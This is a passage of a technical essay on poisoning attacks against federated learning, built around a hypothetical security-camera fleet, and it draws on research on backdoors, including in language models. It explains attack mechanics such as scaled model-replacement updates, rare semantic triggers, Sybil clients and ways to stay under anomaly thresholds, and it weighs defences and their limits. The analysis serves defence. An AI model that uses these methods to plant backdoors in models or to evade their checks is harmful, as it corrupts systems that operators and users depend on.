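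One argument in the preprint overstates how much sampling helps. The preprint gives a 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, chance that an attack lasts five rounds in a row if the server draws 10% of the clients each round, but that is the chance of selecting one particular client all five times. An attacker who controls ten of 100 clients has a 67% chance of getting at least one into any given round, and about a 13% chance of doing so in five consecutive rounds.

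The same preprint lists the defences built into 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. Only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. The rest mostly use plain averaging or variants of it, so they often lack the simple defences that the sceptics consider sufficient.

*XFED* (2026) tests larger malicious shares in a system the size of the camera fleet, with 10,000 clients and 1% of them drawn per round. The damage from its attack grew as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%, and the model eventually became almost unusable. In a smaller setting, a defence called FoolsGold did badly against a few attackers and better against many. It identifies attackers by how closely their updates resemble one another, so it may miss a lone attacker.

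Much of this disagreement is about scale. One per cent of a billion phones is ten million phones, which would cost $250 million at $25 each, while one per cent of the camera fleet is 100 cameras, which one large customer might already own. The company can't simply adopt percentages that experts chose for huge phone systems.

### The botnets of 2026

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), their operators had hijacked more than three million devices worldwide. Most were IoT devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Two of the botnets allegedly targeted devices that firewalls normally shield from the internet. The operators also sold access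 to other criminals, and both groups used the botnets to flood websites and servers with traffic.

A second operation followed in late October. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a backdoor that gave hidden remote access to more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google concluded with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed it deliberately and sold access to criminals. The criminals used the boxes for advertising fraud and to route other people's internet traffic through the owners' connections. The backdoor ran with system-level privileges, could install software silently, and reinstalled itself after a restart if the owner removed it.

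These cases weaken one part of the sceptics' cost argument. Three million devices would be 0.3% of a billion-device system, which is above both of the 2022 limits. An attacker can also rent access to devices that somebody else has already infected. But the three million devices included many different products and were split among several operators, so the total doesn't show what share of any one training system an attacker could control. Estimates of botnet size are also rough. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* cites a range of one to four million for Aisuru and its successor KimWolf alone.

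The criminals had millions of devices and used them for traffic floods, extortion and advertising fraud, which supports another part of the sceptics' argument. Neither the Justice Department nor Google reports that anyone used these devices to poison a model, and there is no sign that the devices were training one.

Neither the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues nor *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* documents an attacker poisoning a deployed federated system. Their evidence comes from simulations. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85% without an attack.

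### One flaw in many cameras

The probability calculation in the previous section assumed that each camera's security fails independently. Real infections tend to cluster by device model, because devices of the same model run the same firmware and have the same flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models in the TV-box case. That averages about 7,100 devices per model. Synthient, another company involved, published a list of 182 model names but warned that the name alone doesn't prove a particular box is infected.

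Suppose one camera model makes up 30% of a fleet of 10,000 devices. An attacker who finds a remotely exploitable flaw in its firmware can use the same program to take over all 3,000 cameras. Finding the flaw takes most of the effort, and breaking into the last 2,900 cameras takes very little. If the manufacturer is the attacker, it doesn't need to look for a flaw.

Two fleets with the same average number of hacked cameras can face very different risks. If each of 10,000 cameras independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the attacker will control about 100 of them, and almost never fewer than 70 or more than 130. If instead the only danger is a flaw shared by 3,000 of the cameras, with a one-in-30 chance of being exploited each year, the average is still 100 cameras a year, but the attacker controls none in most years and 3,000 in a year when the flaw is exploited.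 A defence that can handle an attacker with 1% of the cameras would be enough in nearly every year, but would occasionally face an attacker with 30%.

The company could limit this risk by buying from several suppliers, as long as it finds out who writes each camera's firmware. Videostrong made boxes for other brands as well as its own, so boxes with different brand names could run the same software. More suppliers also mean more firmware to patch, which raises the chance that at least one model has an unpatched flaw. The company would accept more frequent small compromises to make a very large one less likely.

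### Majorities at two levels

The location of the hacked cameras can matter as much as their number. Suppose 10,000 cameras vote on whether to raise or lower each model parameter. If the coordinator counts all the votes directly, an attacker needs to control 5,001 cameras to be certain of winning.

Now let each gateway take a vote among its 100 cameras and report only the winner, with the coordinator following the majority of the 100 gateways. The attacker needs 51 cameras at each of 51 gateways:

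51 × 51 = 2,601

This is about 26% of the fleet, even though the system uses majority votes at every level. The attacker wins even if the other 7,399 cameras all vote the other way. Adding a third level would reduce the share the attacker needs to roughly an eighth.

The attacker's cameras have to be in the right places, however. If 2,601 hacked cameras were scattered at random, each gateway would have about 26, and the attacker would almost certainly not win the vote at any of them. Nor would the attacker win at any gateway if the 3,000 cameras with the shared flaw were spread evenly, with 30 at each. But customers often buy cameras in batches, so one model may be in the majority at some sites and absent from others. If the flawed model makes up just over half the cameras at 51 gateways, an attacker who exploits the firmware flaw can decide the overall vote. An attacker who hacks those 51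 gateways directly doesn't need any cameras.

Mixing different rules can reduce the number of devices an attacker needs. Suppose each gateway averages its devices' updates without limiting their size, and the coordinator then takes a vote based on whether each gateway's average is positive or negative. One hacked camera can send a number large enough to determine its gateway's average, so the attacker would need only one camera at each of 51 gateways, or 0.51% of the fleet.

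These figures assume that the honest cameras all agree. If they don't, an attacker could succeed with fewer cameras. Pure voting is a poor way to train when the clients' data differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 35.1% accuracy for a voting rule on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. But other rules that follow the majority, such as taking the median of each parameter, are vulnerable in the same way when a system applies them at two levels.

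### Clients that don't exist

If a training system accepts any client that follows its protocol, an attacker can create false identities, called Sybil clients, instead of breaking into devices. *MPAF* (2022) introduced the first poisoning attack on federated learning based on such fake clients. It accepts that compromising a large share of genuine clients is unrealistic, but argues that injecting fake ones takes much less effort. The fake clients need no data. They start with a model with random parameters and send updates that pull the shared model towards it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares a range of attackers and finds that this attack requires the least knowledge and skill.

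In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) noticed that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, which cancelled part of the damage. Their stronger attack, PoisonedFL, randomly chooses a direction for each parameter at the start, and all the fake clients keep pushing that way. The attacker also adapts to defences, sending smaller updates if the shared model hasn't moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds.

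In the standard test, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, and the server drew 10% of all clients each round. The attacker didn't know the genuine clients' data or which defence the server used. Across five datasets, with plain averaging and eight defences, the attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model did little better than random guessing, or worse.

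The fake clients made up 17% of the total, so these results don't refute the sceptics' tests at 0.01%. They do challenge the assumption that attackers can't reach 17%. To make up that share of the camera system, an attacker would have to register 2,000 fake cameras alongside the 10,000 real ones. Xie and colleagues note that an attacker can use a laptop to simulate Android phones, and a program that imitates a camera could be simpler still.

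Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a commercial system keeps fake clients out, and say that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its device checks before using federated learning. The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether those checks work.

### What device checks prove

An enrolment check determines which devices may join the training. Checking serial numbers against the company's register is weak, since anyone can copy a number from a label. A better method is to put a different secret key in each camera at the factory. When the camera connects, the coordinator sends it a random number, and the camera signs the number with its key. A program that imitates a camera can't produce a valid signature without a key.

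Hardware attestation also checks the camera's software. As the camera starts, a protected chip computes a fingerprint of each program the camera loads and signs the list of fingerprints. The coordinator compares these with the fingerprints of the approved versions and rejects the camera if they differ.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The client knows a valid number | Someone copied or guessed it |
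| Signature with the camera's key | The client can use a genuine camera's key | Malware is using the key, or someone has extracted it |
| Attestation at startup | The chip measured approved software when the camera started | An attacker exploits a flaw later, or the approved software is itself malicious |
| Repeated attestation | The measured software was unchanged each time | The attacker changes something the chip doesn't measure, or deceives the camera with a staged scene |

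The TV-box case shows why the last two rows matter. Google requires manufacturers to put certified Android devices through compatibility and security tests. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Videostrong got past them by disguising its software and loading the malicious code only after the device's first start. Those tests take place before sale and attestation takes place during use, but a startup check can miss later changes in the same way. Attestation also compares software with an approved version, so if the manufacturer builds a backdoor into that version, every infected device passes.

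Key checks work much better against fake clients. They would keep all 2,000 imitation cameras out of the fleet unless the attacker obtained valid keys, and the company could reject a key that appeared in two places at once. The attacker would have to buy, steal or hack real cameras, which brings back the expense and effort that the sceptics' argument relies on. But the 3,000 cameras with a shared firmware flaw are genuine and run approved software when they start, so they would pass both the key check and attestation at startup.

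## How poisoning works when nobody sees all the data

A camera with a genuine key and approved software can still damage the shared model, because checking the key and software doesn't check the pictures the camera trains on. Poisoned pictures are also a danger in a data centre, but the company can look for them there.

### Poisoned records in one place

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many bad records an attacker needs to poison a language model when one organisation holds all the data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and ended with a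 trigger phrase and gibberish.

The aim was to plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while ordinary accuracy stays high. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger the attacker had chosen and normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share.

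A defender who holds the training text can filter it for gibberish, which might find many of the 250 documents. Fluent poisoned text is harder to filter. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and ordinary German sentences wouldn't look suspicious in a large collection. But once the defender learns the trigger, a text search can find every document that contains it, whether gibberish or fluent, and the defender can remove those documents and train again.

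The 250-document result does not show that 250 bad pictures could backdoor the camera fleet's model. In central training, the computer updates the model after each small batch of records. A poisoned document makes up the same share of its batch however large the collection is, so extra clean data mostly adds more batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned batches. When they put more poisoned documents in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, which fits this explanation.

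The cameras train in parallel, and the coordinator averages their updates. If all 250 bad pictures are on one camera, its local copy of the model may learn the backdoor perfectly, but its update counts for one ten-thousandth of the average. If they are spread across 250 cameras with 1,000 pictures each, each of those cameras trains on one bad picture and 999 others. In both cases, a larger fleet dilutes the poison within each round.

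Uncompromised cameras also keep training on clean data in every round. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. But a compromised camera can reuse the same poisoned pictures in hundreds of rounds. The number of poisoned pictures needed across the fleet could therefore be well above or below 250, and experiments on central training can't show which.

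### Bad records, bad updates and broken cameras

Let T(wₜ, Dₖ) be the update that honest software computes from the current model wₜ and the records Dₖ on camera k. The two methods of poisoning differ in which part the attacker replaces:

- In data poisoning, the attacker replaces Dₖ with other records, D′ₖ, and the camera sends T(wₜ, D′ₖ). The software follows the training procedure.
- In model poisoning, the attacker directly chooses an update, a, and sends that. There need not be any set of records from which honest software would compute a.

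A faulty sensor also turns Dₖ into D′ₖ. A cracked lens can produce the same update as a deliberately blurred picture, so the formula cannot distinguish an accidental fault from intentional data poisoning.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to raise the error rate on inputs in general, while a targeted attack is meant to cause errors on particular inputs or categories. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present but leaves it about as accurate as before on everything else. Label flipping, which means training on deliberately false labels, can serve either goal. Random false labels make the model worse overall, while labelling every intruder as staff makes it worse at recognising intruders.

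These attacks leave different evidence:

| | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | What a data centre could find in the records | What the updates may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Usually little change from one camera | Blurred, dark or frozen pictures | A lasting oddity that begins with the fault |
| Untargeted data poisoning | Falls if there is enough poison | False labels or strange pictures | Unusual directions or sizes |
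| Backdoor through data poisoning | Little change | The trigger, if somebody knows what to look for | Small differences, mainly while the model is learning the backdoor |
| Model poisoning | Depends on the goal | Nothing, since the update needs no records | Anything from a huge update to one of normal size |

A coordinator that sees individual updates can check whether a camera's updates shift whenever the company changes its filter. If they do, a person or a program is probably adapting to the filter, because a cracked lens wouldn't respond to the change. An attacker could still be responsible if the updates don't shift, since someone who poisons the pictures once and leaves doesn't adapt either.

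Attackers can also reduce the traces that poisoned data leave in the updates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *PCDM* that label flipping visibly changes the mix of labels a client trains on, and that adding noise to pictures makes its updates statistical outliers. Pictures from an older type of image generator avoid some of these signs but make the client's models suspiciously consistent. They used a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, to produce more varied poisoned pictures, and report that these did more damage with fewer anomalies on five datasets.

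### How one client can take over an average

Model poisoning is powerful because plain averaging accepts an update of any size. Suppose n clients have equal amounts of data. One sends a, and the honest updates of the others add up to S. The new model is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (a + S)/n

If the attacker wants the new model to be X, a version with a backdoor, solving for a gives

a = n(X − wₜ) − S

The attacker doesn't know S, but honest updates begin to cancel one another out late in training, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). S is then close to zero, so a is approximately n(X − wₜ). The attacker's client therefore sends the change the attacker wants, multiplied by the number of clients. The factor would be 10,000 in the camera fleet. It was 100 in the 2018 experiments because the server also scaled the combined update.

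Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on an image classifier with 100 clients and a next-word model with about 80,000. One backdoor, for example, made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and another made the next-word model complete a certain sentence with a chosen brand name. One hostile client in a single round raised the success rate on such inputs to almost 100% without reducing the models' ordinary accuracy. Data poisoning alone failed in the same single-round test.

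The gap was also large when attackers could take part repeatedly. Model poisoning with 1% of the image classifier's clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. For the next-word model, eight clients were enough for model poisoning to reach a 50% success rate. Data poisoning needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

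An update that is 100 times too large leaves obvious evidence. Treat an update as a list of parameter changes, and let its length, ‖Δ‖, be the square root of the sum of their squares. The coordinator can set a maximum length C and shrink any longer update without changing its direction:

Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

If C is 1 and there are 100 equally weighted clients, each client can move the average by at most 0.01 per round, even if it multiplies its update by a billion. Replacing a client's honest update with a malicious one can change the average by up to 0.02, because the two updates could each have length 1 and point in opposite directions.

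The limit slows an attacker but doesn't stop one. A client that pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds can contribute a total movement of 1, although honest clients' updates may cancel part of it. Twenty clients working together can contribute 0.2 in a single round. The limit is also hard to choose, because a low one slows learning from honest clients, especially cameras with unusual scenes, and a high one lets the attacker make larger changes.

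In the camera fleet, a hacked camera's influence depends on who applies the limit. If the gateways shrink the individual updates, each camera can move the model by at most 0.0001 per round. If only the coordinator shrinks the 100 gateway totals, a hacked camera can send an enormous update, dominate its gateway's total and use that gateway's entire allowance of 0.01, which is 100 times as much. The company would still need a cap on reported picture counts.

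Limiting the length of an update does not restrict its direction. An update that uncompromised software computes from poisoned pictures may have a normal length and pass unchanged.

### Triggers that ordinary data seldom contain

A backdoor is hard to find by testing when its trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary pictures. A test set of 10,000 random pictures has about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if it does, one wrong answer lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, a drop that an engineer is unlikely to investigate.

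A backdoor also tends to last longer when its trigger is rare. In the image classifier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car worked better than one triggered by green cars. They think green cars were closer to the honest clients' pictures, so honest training was more likely to overwrite that backdoor. In the next-word model, backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner. Word-specific parameters made up 94% of that model, and a client changed them only for words in its own data. If nobody else used the trigger words, those words' parameters stayed almost as the attacker had left them.

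The burglar's distinctive jacket works well as a trigger because a standard test won't include it, and no uncompromised camera has pictures of other people wearing it to correct the model. Its rarity doesn't hinder the burglar, since he brings the jacket with him.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor because the trigger is part of the scene, whereas a pixel-pattern backdoor needs somebody to alter the digital image. They argue that Neural Cleanse, the repair method that helped in Alqattan's experiments, works only against pixel patterns in classifiers with few categories. A company that relied on it could therefore miss a backdoor triggered by the jacket.

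### Poison spread over many clients

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the enlarged update among them. *CRFL* (2021) describes such an attack, in which the hostile clients train honestly until an agreed round and then all send enlarged updates together. They could also spread the change over many rounds, which would bring each update closer to normal size but give the company more time to notice a pattern.

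*XFED* showed in 2026 that infected devices can mount a coordinated attack without communicating with each other or submitting identical or nearly identical updates. Coordinated attacks usually involve both, which makes them easier to detect. In the paper's scenario, the same malware infects many devices, and each device computes a bad update from its own data and the shared models it has received. The devices don't exchange messages, so a firewall has none to catch. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the defence. On the same dataset, 5% was enough to overcome five of the defences.

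XFED is an untargeted attack, so any accuracy test would reveal a drop as large as 81 points. The company would know something was wrong but have fewer clues about which devices were responsible. Accuracy fell least with FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one it computes from its own trusted data.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tests an attack in which none of the clients are malicious. The attacker only plants poisoned examples in public data that honest clients later train on. In the experiments, ten clients trained language models with seven billion parameters to answer questions, and the trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread across all the clients, the backdoor worked in 93% to nearly 100% of cases.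 Even with 2% poisoned, the success rate was above 70%.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the poisoned share at 10% and increased the number of poisoned clients from one to four. The success rate rose from under 1% to over 60%. This may show that the same amount of poison is more effective when spread across more clients. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the 10% refers to all the examples or only to those on the affected clients. In the second case, four affected clients would hold four times as much poison as one.

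Two of the three defences tested against such attacks kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned examples. All three failed when most clients did. These results are more favourable to the defender than the paper's summary, which describes existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective".

The evidence also faded during training. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the affected clients pushed the shared model towards the backdoor. The push rose quickly, peaked and then shrank, because a model that already has the backdoor has nothing more to learn from the poisoned examples. From then on, the affected clients' updates looked much like other clients' updates. The researchers could measure this because they knew which clients held poisoned data. A coordinator wouldn't have that information, and might find little evidence if it kept only the updates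 from the last few rounds.

Data poisoning does not always work this well. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that averaging can dilute falsely labelled data until the attack has little effect. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a classifier for simple sketches on ten clients and had varying numbers of them poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure. A backdoor worked in 21.9% of cases with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five and only 54.7% with all ten. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points.

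Perifanis and Pavlidis explain the strength of the attacks by how much poisoned data reached the average, not by the percentage of malicious clients. Malicious clients can contribute very different amounts of poisoned data. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results may also come from what each system trained. The sketch classifier started out accurate, and the clients could change only its last layer, about 1.3% of its parameters, which may have made a backdoor harder to insert. The FLTrust defence cut the attack success rate to 1.8% with three malicious clients and 4.0% with five, but gave no protection when all ten were malicious.

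### An intrusion detector that learned to ignore malware

The closest experiment to an IoT fleet is *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020), which attacked a system that watches network traffic for signs of hacked devices. Each home or office has a security gateway that is also its Wi-Fi router. The gateway records the traffic of local devices and trains a model of what is normal for each type of device. A central server averages the gateways' models, so the gateways are the clients.

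The attacker hacked some of the IoT devices but none of the gateways. The hacked devices added small amounts of malicious traffic to their normal traffic, and the gateways trained on the mixture as usual. Because this kind of detector treats whatever it trains on as normal, the attacker didn't need to falsify any labels. The attacker wanted to create a backdoor that would make the finished detector accept the malware's traffic.

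The data came from 46 real devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The malicious traffic came from five devices infected with the IoT malware Mirai and covered 13 kinds of attack activity. For the main test, the researchers divided traffic from one type of Netatmo device among 100 simulated gateways.

The amount of malicious traffic had to stay low enough for the existing detector to miss it. In a separate test with five device types, the detector raised an alarm on average once there were about 37 units of malicious traffic for every 100 units of normal traffic. The main tests gave these results:

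| Defence on the server | Gateways with hacked devices | Malicious traffic per 100 units of normal traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 35 | The detector accepted 100% of the malicious traffic |
| Sort models into two groups and discard the smaller one | 25 of 100 | 20 | 100% accepted after three rounds |
| Same | 25 of 100 | 30 | The server removed the poisoned models |
| Limit the length of updates and add random noise | 25 of 100 | 20 or more | 100% accepted after four rounds |

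In the test without defences, the detector still recognised all normal traffic correctly, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning. If each gateway recorded the same amount of normal traffic, malicious traffic made up about 6.5% of all the training data.

The length limit failed because the poisoned updates weren't unusually long and a quarter of the gateways sent them. At the highest level of added noise tested, the backdoor still worked and the detector's accuracy on normal traffic fell to 94.2%.

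The attack's main setting, 35 units of malicious traffic, is only just below the average alarm level, which varied between device types. The grouping defence was already effective at 30, and the attacker had to stay at about 20 to get past it. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the system worked. Even so, the experiment shows that an attacker can backdoor the shared model without controlling any clients.

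Later work on label flipping in intrusion detectors gives mixed results. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few malicious participants reduced accuracy by 10.53% in a hierarchical system. Most of the harm was in the categories the attackers targeted. The paper's own defence identified all the malicious participants and restored accuracy to its original 95%.

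In *BRFID* (2026), by contrast, one of three clients flipped labels and the combined detector stayed stable at all four poisoning rates tested. The server combined the clients' classifiers into an ensemble, so the two honest clients' classifiers may have outvoted the attacker's. The attacker's classifier became less accurate as the attacker flipped more labels, and the server could measure this without seeing any client's data. A backdoor like the one in the Mirai experiment wouldn't be detectable this way, because it leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

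### A misleading poster

Suppose a customer hangs a life-size poster of a courier in front of one of the cameras. The poster sets off an alarm every night, and a guard correctly dismisses it. The camera trains on the picture with its correct label, reports an accurate picture count and sends the unaltered update computed by its approved software. The shared model shifts slightly towards classifying people in that uniform as harmless.

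If the customer put up the poster to mislead the model, this is data poisoning. It isn't model poisoning, because the update comes from real records, and it isn't a sensor fault, because the camera films accurately. If the customer put up the same poster to advertise a courier service, it isn't poisoning at all, even though the pictures and the update are identical. The definition depends on the customer's intent, which can't be determined by measuring the update.

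It is also unclear whether the camera belongs in the compromised fraction, because the customer controls what it films but not what it sends. If the customer is an attacker, the camera should still count as compromised for an aggregation rule that relies on an honest majority, since the rule uses only updates and the camera's update is misleading. The honest gateways in the Mirai experiment were in the same position. Zhao and colleagues call such participants "affected clients", which avoids blaming the device.

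One poster affects one update in 10,000, and experiments with data poisoning suggest that this would seldom be enough to change the model's behaviour. But a national courier company might advertise outside 3,000 of the sites, and the updates from all those cameras would push the model in the same direction. A burglar could then buy the courier's uniform and exploit the resulting weakness, even though nobody had planted it.

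The company would struggle to decide what to do about the camera. If it concludes that the camera was hacked and replaces it, the new camera will film the same poster. To see the cause, the company would need the pictures, and would have to ask the person it suspects for them.

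## Why differences between honest devices hide malicious ones

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of any update that is far from most others. This works well when honest devices send similar updates. But cameras, for example, each film a different scene, so an honest camera's update may look as unusual as a hacked one's.

### Three rules for combining updates

The simplest robust rule is the median. For each parameter, the coordinator sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

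Krum compares whole updates. The company first estimates f, the number of malicious clients among the n that take part. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The coordinator takes the update with the smallest total as the result and discards the others.

Suppose seven cameras each send a value for one parameter, and two of the cameras are malicious. The table compares the rules on two sets of honest values with the same average:

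| | Honest values close together | Honest values spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cameras send | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 5 |
| Malicious cameras send | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| Average of the honest values | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Plain average of all seven | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Median | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, removing two from each end | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| Krum, with f = 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With the close values, Krum compares each camera with its three nearest neighbours. The camera that sent 1.0 gets a total of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of the seven, while the one that sent 9 gets about 117. All three rules give results within 0.2 of the honest average.

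With the spread-out values, the errors are between 0.7 and 1.0. The camera that sent 5 might be the only one that films snow, but the median and Krum return almost the same result as they would without that camera. The trimmed mean overshoots because it removes two malicious high values and two honest low ones.

All three rules rely on honest updates lying close together. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) explains that training with Krum is proven to converge only when the variation among updates is small compared with their average. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may send anything.) Dang and colleagues point out that when data differ severely, honest updates "may already appear as outliers".

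The rules can fail even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest clients, about half holding the value +1 and the rest −1. The average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1.

### Ninety zeros and ten ones

A cleverer formula cannot remove this problem entirely, because different situations can produce the same reports. Suppose each of the 100 gateways reports one number. Ninety report 0 and ten report 1. There are two possible explanations:

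- All 100 gateways are honest, and the ten serve sites that work at night. The right result is the average of all the reports, 0.1.
- The ten gateways are malicious. The right result is the average of the other 90 reports, 0.

The coordinator receives the same 100 numbers whether the ten gateways are honest or malicious, so a rule that uses only those numbers must return the same result, x, in both cases. Its error is |x − 0.1| if the gateways are honest and |x| if they are malicious. These errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one is 0.05 or more. Returning 0.05 gives the smallest worst-case error, because it is wrong by 0.05 in both cases.

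The median and Krum return 0, which is right if the ten gateways are malicious and wrong by 0.1 if they are night sites. The plain average returns 0.1, which is right if they are night sites and wrong by 0.1 if they are malicious. Choosing between the two answers at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.1. Waiting doesn't help either, since malicious gateways can keep reporting 1 for as long as real night sites would.

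Robust rules are still useful. If the ten malicious gateways reported 1,000 instead of 1, the plain average would jump to 100, but the median would stay at 0. The remaining threat is an attacker who sends only values that an honest but unusual site might send.

The argument works for any numbers. Suppose a fraction f of the gateways report d and the rest report 0. The right result is fd or 0, so the guaranteed error is at least fd/2. If all the gateways are honest, the variance of their reports, v, is f(1 − f)d². Squaring the error and substituting v gives

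error² ≥ f²d²/4 = fv / (4(1 − f))

For the 100 gateways, v is 0.09 and the formula gives 0.0025, the square of 0.05. The unavoidable squared error grows with the product of the compromised fraction and the variance of honest updates. It is zero only if no client is malicious or all honest clients send the same update.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for a whole training run. Whatever method the coordinator uses, there are cases in which the squared distance between the finished model and the best one cannot fall below an amount proportional to the compromised fraction times the variance between honest clients, even with more rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that a suitable robust rule comes within a constant factor of this limit, so better rules alone can bring little further improvement.

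### When most clients have no opinion

An attacker with 10% of the gateways can block all learning about a subject such as snow, which is worse than adding a fixed error. Suppose one parameter affects only how the model treats snow. Eighty gateways have no snowy pictures and report 0, ten have snowy pictures and report +1, and ten malicious ones report −1. The honest average is +1/9 if the negative reports are false and −1/9 if the positive ones are. The coordinator cannot determine which reports are false, so it cannot determine even in which direction to move the parameter.

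Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out when this can happen. The breakdown point is the malicious share at which no method can guarantee a useful result. Earlier theory put it at one half. Allouah and colleagues assume that honest clients' gradients (the slopes that tell each client how to change its parameters) satisfy

variance between honest clients ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

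G² is the disagreement that remains even at the best model. B² measures how much further apart the clients can be while the model is still learning. The breakdown point is then

1 / (2 + B²)

In the snow example, the variance of the honest reports is 8/81 and the square of their average is 1/81. If that ratio stays the same and G is close to zero, B² is 8 and the breakdown point is 10%. The proof uses a similar arrangement, with two small groups that pull strongly towards different models and a large group that hardly pulls. Since either small group could be the malicious one, every possible model is bad in at least one case.

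Below the breakdown point, the guaranteed error is proportional to f / (n − (2 + B²)f), where f is now the number of malicious clients rather than a fraction. With n = 100 clients and B² = 4, this expression is 0.07 for five malicious clients, 0.25 for ten and 1.5 for 15. Tripling the number of malicious clients from five to 15 makes the bound 21 times as large.

These bounds describe worst cases. Karimireddy and colleagues identify one exception, a model with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. As such a model improves, the honest updates shrink and become more alike, so an attacker who keeps trying to shift the model stands out. Large neural networks often nearly meet this condition. The camera model may not, because no single model can fit the data when guards label similar pictures in opposite ways.

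### Measured losses on even and uneven data

Li and colleagues compared eight robust rules, along with plain averaging, in a simulation of 20 clients, five of them malicious. All clients took part in every round. In one version, each client received a random sample of CIFAR-10's colour photographs. In the other, the researchers divided the ten categories so unevenly that every client lacked some of them. The table gives the trained models' accuracy in per cent, with the worst result from six attack settings. Random guessing would score 10%.

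| Rule | Even data, no attack | Even data, worst attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.2 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| Median | 80.7 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 17.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 18.6 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 54.5 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 24.3 |

ClippedClustering, the paper's own rule, shortens overlong updates, sorts all updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. It did best on uneven data, but the worst attack still cut its accuracy by more than half.

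Uneven data alone cut Krum's accuracy by 45 percentage points, because Krum bases each new model on one client's update and no client had all the categories. An attack called A Little Is Enough, which sends updates that differ only slightly from the honest average, raised Krum's accuracy from 27.1% to 47.4%. This is probably because Krum selected the malicious updates and they represented the fleet better than any honest client's update did.

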